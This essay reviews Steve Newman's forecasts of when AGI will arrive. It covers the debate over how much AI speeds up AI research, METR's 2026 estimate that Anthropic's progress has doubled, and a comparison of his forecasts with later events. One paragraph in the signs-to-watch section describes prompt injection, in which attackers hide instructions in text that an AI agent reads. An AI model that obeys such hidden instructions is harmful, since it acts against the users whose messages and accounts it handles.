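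In his reply about definitions, Lifland wrote that the multiplier covers everything researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research abilities, but he preferred to treat data collection separately. Newman had used data collection as one of his main examples of work that might resist automation. So a superhuman AI researcher might still have to wait for human experts to supply data, unless it could learn without them, as Greenblatt expected.

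Greenblatt pointed out that Hofstadter's Law does not affect a multiplier, because a multiplier compares AI's pace with the human pace and unexpected difficulties slow both. The law could still apply to the estimates of how long humans alone would take, but those were already long. One of AI 2027's authors discounted the law because he had repeatedly underestimated AI. As a result, his median date for AGI had moved in three years from about 2060 to about 2031.

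### What Newman withdrew and what he kept

Newman accepted the correction in a follow-up post. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that excels at the work of people with that job title, and had assumed that building better models also requires a lot of other work. Under the broader definition, he withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's Law would limit progress after each milestone.

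The broader definition makes the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably need to match the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. If so, people must build something close to a general superhuman intellect without a superhuman AI researcher to help. Newman saw a similar problem one step earlier. A superhuman coder that can handle months of work must plan, manage its time and make good judgements throughout, and people must build it without a superhuman coder to help. He said he might lengthen his estimates for these early steps.

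Underestimating the human work required delays the forecast most in the early stages, when AI speeds up research least. If the path to a superhuman AI researcher takes ten more years of human work than AI 2027 assumes, a fivefold speedup reduces the delay to two years. The same ten years of extra work between a superintelligent researcher and ASI, at a speedup of 250 times, would add about two weeks. Before the superhuman coder, when the model has AI speeding up research by at most 1.6 times, it would add at least six years.

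Newman kept two cruxes, questions whose answers would change his mind. One is how fast AI improves at messy tasks and tasks whose results are hard to check. Lifland had argued that these tasks differ less from coding than they seem to, since a months-long coding project also contains many steps that are hard to grade. The other is whether such large speed-ups are possible while the supply of computing power, real-world data and human experts grows little. Newman wanted someone to list everything that goes into a new model, because he suspected that the debate was leaving out much of the work. He still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, though he said this might be a failure of his intuition.

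Newman also partly gave up Hofstadter's Law, accepting that years of underestimating AI count against it. He offered another explanation, which he admitted he could not prove, that recent progress may have been fast but may also have revealed how much further there was to go.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

Newman had suggested watching how wide a range of AI research tasks AI speeds up. Modest speedups across a growing range of tasks would support the AI 2027 model, while large speedups on a few would count against it.

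In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far, an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks its staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

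Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which leaves Newman's first crux open. METR wrote that AI could not yet make major advances in the central steps of training without human help. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers must partly trust METR's judgement.

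In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) challenges the 80% figure, arguing that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra power as a separate cause reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute is not enough to rebut this, because a company can expand its experiments without expanding its training runs at the same rate.

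The AI Futures Project took METR's figures largely at face value. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that companies do not deliberately slow down. METR's report was their biggest reason, so if Tadepalli's argument is right, it would weaken the forecast considerably. Another of their methods, which is close to the test Newman proposed, extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated and gives a date of late 2027.

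They also use a newer definition of the superhuman AI researcher milestone, which is now reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Because this compares the two workforces as a whole, AI could reach the milestone while still doing some activities worse than people, if its speed and other strengths made up for them. Greenblatt's original reply relied on a milestone that allowed no important weakness, so Newman's worry about activities that are hard to automate could apply again, in a milder form, under the newer definition.

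Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement does not measure how much faster progress has become, so it is weaker evidence about multipliers than METR's estimate.

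### Why a doubling does not settle the larger speed-ups

METR's result counts against the view that AI could hardly speed up research. It also surprised people who took the possibility seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But AI 2027's forecast depends on multipliers of 25 and 250, and a doubling is compatible with very different limits on how large the speed-up can get.

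In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must already be working if AI progress has doubled in pace. That progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute growth has not sped up, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays the same, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

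Much of the gain in labour therefore already does not carry over to overall progress, as Newman's bottleneck argument would suggest. How much is lost at higher speeds depends on the kind of bottleneck. The table starts from the top of Cotra's initial range, with labour nine times as fast and software progress three times as fast. Amdahl's Law fits that starting point if a quarter of the work cannot speed up at all. Cotra's simple model, in which software progress grows with the square root of labour, fits it equally well. The table leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

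| Speed-up of research labour | Software progress if a quarter of the work stays at the old speed | Software progress under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 100 times | 3.9 times | 10 times |
| 900 times | 4 times | 30 times |
| 62,500 times | 4 times | 250 times |

Greenblatt's 30 copies at 30 times human speed amount to at most 900 times as much labour. That is enough for AI 2027's multiplier of 25 under the square-root rule, but under a fixed bottleneck progress never exceeds four times the old pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also concludes that the doubling is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but does not test the more moderate view that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson adds that the value of some algorithms may become apparent only in larger training runs, which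 faster researchers cannot replace.

A multiplier of 250 is harder to reach even on the favourable assumption, because it takes about 70 times as much labour as Greenblatt's fast copies provide. The remaining gain would have to come from more labour or from AI that chooses experiments far better than any person. Greenblatt estimates that such an AI could make 100 times better use of computing power, but he is still extrapolating from differences between human researchers, and the doubling at Anthropic does not test his estimate.

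## Later essays and how the forecasts compare with events since

Newman gives few dates for AGI in his essays from August 2025 on. He became less sure over that period, though not steadily, that AGI was far off, and he found it harder to say what AI still lacked.

### August 2025: something is missing

Newman published *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. He had drafted it before the launch, which he found so uneventful that he left his points unchanged. He no longer claimed to know what separated current models from AGI. He had previously named memory and continuous learning, and possibly judgement and insight, but he now thought all of these were debatable. ChatGPT, for instance, already had a form of memory. He concluded only that something must be missing, because there was still a lot that AI could not do.

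The candidate he discussed most was sample-efficient learning, the ability to learn a skill from a few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while the taxi company Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours and were still being prepared for motorways and snow. A reader objected that the years before driving lessons should count too, so a person takes about fifteen years to learn. Counting those years, which contain roughly 88,000 waking hours, narrows the gap greatly but still leaves it more than tenfold.

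Some people held that models already learn quickly from examples in a prompt. Newman replied that such models should then be able to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a couple of examples, yet models struggled with the second and third versions. That evidence no longer held by November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the third version, and 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

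Newman also gave two reasons to expect models to have trouble with long projects. First, models learn to carry out tasks by attempting them and being adjusted after each success or failure, which yields roughly one bit of information per attempt, or one bit a month for a month-long project. The obstacle is smaller than that rate suggests, because models work faster than people and a company can run many attempts at once. Second, he argued that splitting a project into subtasks for separate agents loses what each agent learns along the way, such as a useful way to test the code or a hint that the whole design is wrong.

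Newman therefore doubted that task lengths would start to double faster than every seven months. Others had argued that an AI able to finish a one-month project is nearly ready for a two-month one. Newman thought a two-month project might require extra skills, such as spending the first two weeks on prototypes. He knew of signs that the doubling time had fallen to four months, but thought there was too little data to be confident. The faster pace has continued. His reasoning may still be partly right, since Fithian found that progress gets harder once tasks exceed about half an hour, though developers have still made rapid progress on those longer tasks.

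Mathematics moved furthest from what Newman expected. He noted that models solved the difficult problems of the FrontierMath benchmark "the wrong way", by brute force or by knowing some obscure theorem, and he suspected that real insight was not a short step away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that scores later reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd adds that in September AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, although formal validation could take several years. By October, he writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematicians may still find some AI proofs unenlightening, but the models are no longer limited to problems with known answers.

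### November 2025 to January 2026: the coding agents

Evidence from programmers next shifted Newman's views. In *Hyperproductivity*, published on 19 November, Newman (2025) described people who had handed their direct work to AI agents and spent their own time improving the agents' tools. Liu Xiaopai, a programmer in Beijing working mostly alone, ran one or two dozen products and reported over $1 million a year in profit. The entrepreneur Jesse Vincent had built a toolkit that could add new skills to itself. It tested a new skill by checking that an agent failed a task without it and then passed with it. Vincent also told the agent to keep a journal of failed approaches, which partly addressed Newman's worry that agents lose what they learn.

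Newman had recently repeated that full automation of software engineering was years away, and he now called his confidence in that forecast "shaken, but not yet broken". As far as he knew, all these projects were new and small, whereas most developers maintain large, old ones. The teams were also exceptional and chose work that suited their tools. He added that an agent reviewing its own code catches obvious errors but not necessarily failures of judgement.

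Newman listed what would show that the practice was more than a niche: many more such teams, ready-made toolkits, use on large projects and use outside software. He most wanted to see whether it caught on inside the leading AI companies, and the few reports he had suggested that it had not. That changed within a year. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). In November METR estimated that the pace of progress at the company had doubled.

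In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a Second Thoughts essay from about December 2025, Newman described how large AI's long-run effects could be. He was waiting for AI to become more adaptable than people, so that it could learn a new job faster than displaced workers. He would not be surprised if this happened in "a matter of decades", and noted that writing "decades" instead of "a decade" made him a sceptic in much of the AI community. He saw a strong case for world-transforming AI within 50 years, conceivably far sooner, but discounted claims about the next few years.

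Newman argued mainly from how far computers had come since 1975, when the forefront of AI was rule-based medical programs that never reached real use. He thought another 50 years of such progress would almost certainly produce extraordinary machines. This argument supports a latest date better than an earliest one, because it doesn't rule out such machines arriving within five years. Newman also treated bottlenecks as temporary here. In his hypothetical example, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where permits and job losses aren't a concern, and multiply to ten trillion by 2075.

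One reader doubted that the improvement was in adaptability. GPT-4o had produced gibberish when the reader's father tried to use it to transcribe handwritten documents, and no retraining by the user would have helped. The father had to wait for Gemini 3, which could transcribe them.

By about January 2026, Newman was among the engineers who said Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was revolutionising their work. The Second Thoughts essay *Discarding the Shaft-and-Belt Model of Software Development* compares the change to the arrival of electric motors, which let factories power each machine separately instead of running them all from one big steam engine. Newman expected AI to replace some mass-market programs with small ones built for a single person or team, at almost no cost. Agents still struggled with large projects, and he thought they were nowhere near building something like Photoshop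 on their own. The essay gives no date for AGI.

### April 2026: perhaps five years

In April 2026 Newman told the podcast host Nathan Labenz that AI with the full depth and range of human ability was still "quite a ways" off, which "might only be like five years now" (Cognitive Revolution, *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*). They were discussing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found large numbers of security flaws and built working attacks from many of them. Newman had not used it. He was impressed, but said that if Mythos had earned 300 points, matching people at everything would take about 50,000.

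Newman was less sure than he sounded about how far AI still had to go. He could not find good examples of what it was missing, and worried that this meant he was wrong. He suspected that examples were hard to find because people do not ask AI to do things it cannot do, and so seldom see it fail.

Newman's view depended on three things he did not know: which skills go into improving a model (for example, how much the designer of a training exercise gains from years of experience), how easily superhuman coding would carry over to fields such as marketing or teaching, and whether robots would take decades more. He granted that someone could tell a plausible story in which AI research was automated within a year.

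The table sets his estimates side by side.

| When | What Newman expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs is "highly unlikely" within four years | After November 2027 |
| January 2025 | AGI in the fast scenario | End of 2028 |
| January 2025 | No AGI yet in the slow scenario | After 2035 |
| Spring 2025 | At least ten years to fully human-level AI on METR's older trend, though he no longer ruled out AGI within five | 2035, possibly by 2030 |
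| About December 2025 | AI more adaptable than people within "decades" | No single date |
| April 2026 | AI with the full range of human ability in perhaps five years | About 2031 |

The rows do not all describe the same thing. Newman's definition of AGI includes much physical work, but in April he treated robots as a separate question, so AGI by his definition could come later than 2031. Even so, going from "decades" to perhaps five years in about four months is a large change of emphasis. It came after he had begun building about 15 of his own software projects with AI.

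Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (19 May 2026) gives no date for AGI but explains why the next few years matter so much. The world's AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 because chip factories could switch production from other uses to AI. On the conventional forecast, AI will take up most of the world's advanced chipmaking by 2030, and growth in computing capacity will have to slow. Newman thought AI might make up for this by contributing to its own development, which he saw starting in 2026. If it does not, and AGI has not arrived by about 2030, AGI could take considerably longer.

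In October 2026, Newman's newsletter published *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), a guest post about his institute's annual conference, The Curve. The post quotes Newman telling the audience that it was "becoming impossible for any one of us to make sense of developments". Newman offered no timeline there. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested five to ten years for a minimal form of superintelligence, and many attendees expected it sooner.

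### The signs to watch

Newman's January 2025 essay listed developments that would suggest a fast path to AGI if they appeared in 2025 and 2026, a period that is now almost over.

| Sign | By December 2026 | Dated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models useful beyond maths and code | Partly met | In May 2026 Newman was paying $200 a month for OpenAI's "Pro" research agent |
| Work outside the chat window | Met | By May 2026 agents were using so much computing power that providers were tightening their limits |
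| Resistance to trickery | Unmet | In April 2026 Newman still would not let an AI answer his email |
| Agents on multi-hour tasks | Met for well-specified tasks | METR's 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd |
| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | Partly met | At the end of 2025 people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd |
| Larger models | Partly met, on weak evidence | In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive presented a model with 2 trillion parameters |
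| Data-centre spending | Met | Companies spent roughly $500 billion in 2025 |
| A breakthrough every year | Partly met | In December 2025 many engineers took up Claude Code after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 |

The criterion of usefulness beyond maths and code is only partly met, because models still did poorly in Epoch AI's and METR's late-2026 tests of realistic work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also lists AI's difficulty in running a business among its main evidence.

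The risk of AI agents being tricked puzzled Newman. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. Each new model seemed to fall for it less often, and he had heard only one or two stories of serious harm. Yet he said everyone agreed that the whole system was insecure "if you trust it with anything", and he did not see how this would resolve. Even a low failure rate is a risk for someone whose agent reads hundreds of messages a day, some from strangers.

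Companies rarely disclose the size of their models, which is usually measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Newman wrote in August 2025 that it was unclear whether anyone had released a model larger than GPT-4, which the best public estimate put at 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia's figure of 2 trillion is only slightly higher. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Claude Mythos uses about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that GPT-4 used about an eighth of its total. If both guesses are right, Mythos uses about three and a half times as many parameters at a time as GPT-4 did. Each early generation of OpenAI's models was at least ten times as large as the one before.

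The yearly breakthrough matters most for Newman's dates, because he arrived at his date of the end of 2028 by counting breakthroughs. Claude Code's success in December 2025 is a breakthrough only if crossing a threshold counts as one. In April, Newman described such moments by comparing AI to a virus that dies out when each patient infects 0.9 others but spreads worldwide at 1.1. Todd attributes the period's progress to four methods, all in use by March 2025: training on more data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the model. If existing methods can take AI this far, the number of breakthroughs still needed is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

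### Which expectations held

Newman's clearest error was underestimating how fast AI would progress on long tasks. In 2023 he thought AI was unlikely to be usable for exploratory, iterative work by 2027, but coding agents were doing such work by the end of 2025. Agents are already more capable than the weak ones in his slow scenario. His fast scenario had agents becoming useful in 2026, which is about right.

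Newman's forecasts have been more accurate on how slowly new AI abilities change the world. In *Hyperproductivity* he wrote that if Microsoft's engineers worked ten times faster, Windows would not become ten times better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in a 2026 study, which MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

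Those numbers are consistent with Amdahl's Law. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up about 36% of the work. Liu Xiaopai told an interviewer that engineers are 20 to 30% of the staff at a normal Chinese internet company, and that share would give a rise of 15 to 24%. The comparison is rough because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. The study may also miss some of the benefit, because programs that people build only for themselves, like Newman's own tools, may not appear as releases or downloads.

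Several of Newman's expectations cannot be judged yet. In 2023 he predicted that AI would not be able to do 99% of remote jobs within four years, a period that ends in November 2027. He looks likely to be right, given how often people at OpenAI still step in when agents work on longer tasks. His claim that full automation of software engineering was years away is only a year old and faces a hard test soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as next summer. The dates of 2028, 2031 and 2035 are further off.

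### Compared with other forecasters

Many others, like Newman, expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

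| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, awaiting formal validation |

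Todd included his own forecasts, which were better than most but still too slow. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. AI 2027, which Newman had thought too fast, ranked among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted.

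Todd traces many of his errors to early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Newman gave the old trend more weight, and in August 2025 he was still treating seven months as the normal doubling time.

Most of Todd's questions concern benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where results are easy to measure. Newman had long said that AI would advance fastest in such areas, so these outcomes count more against the pace he expected than against his view that messy work would lag. The slower expectation was correct for the broadest measures, GDP and employment. Todd and most other forecasters predicted no large effect on either by now, and Todd has found none.
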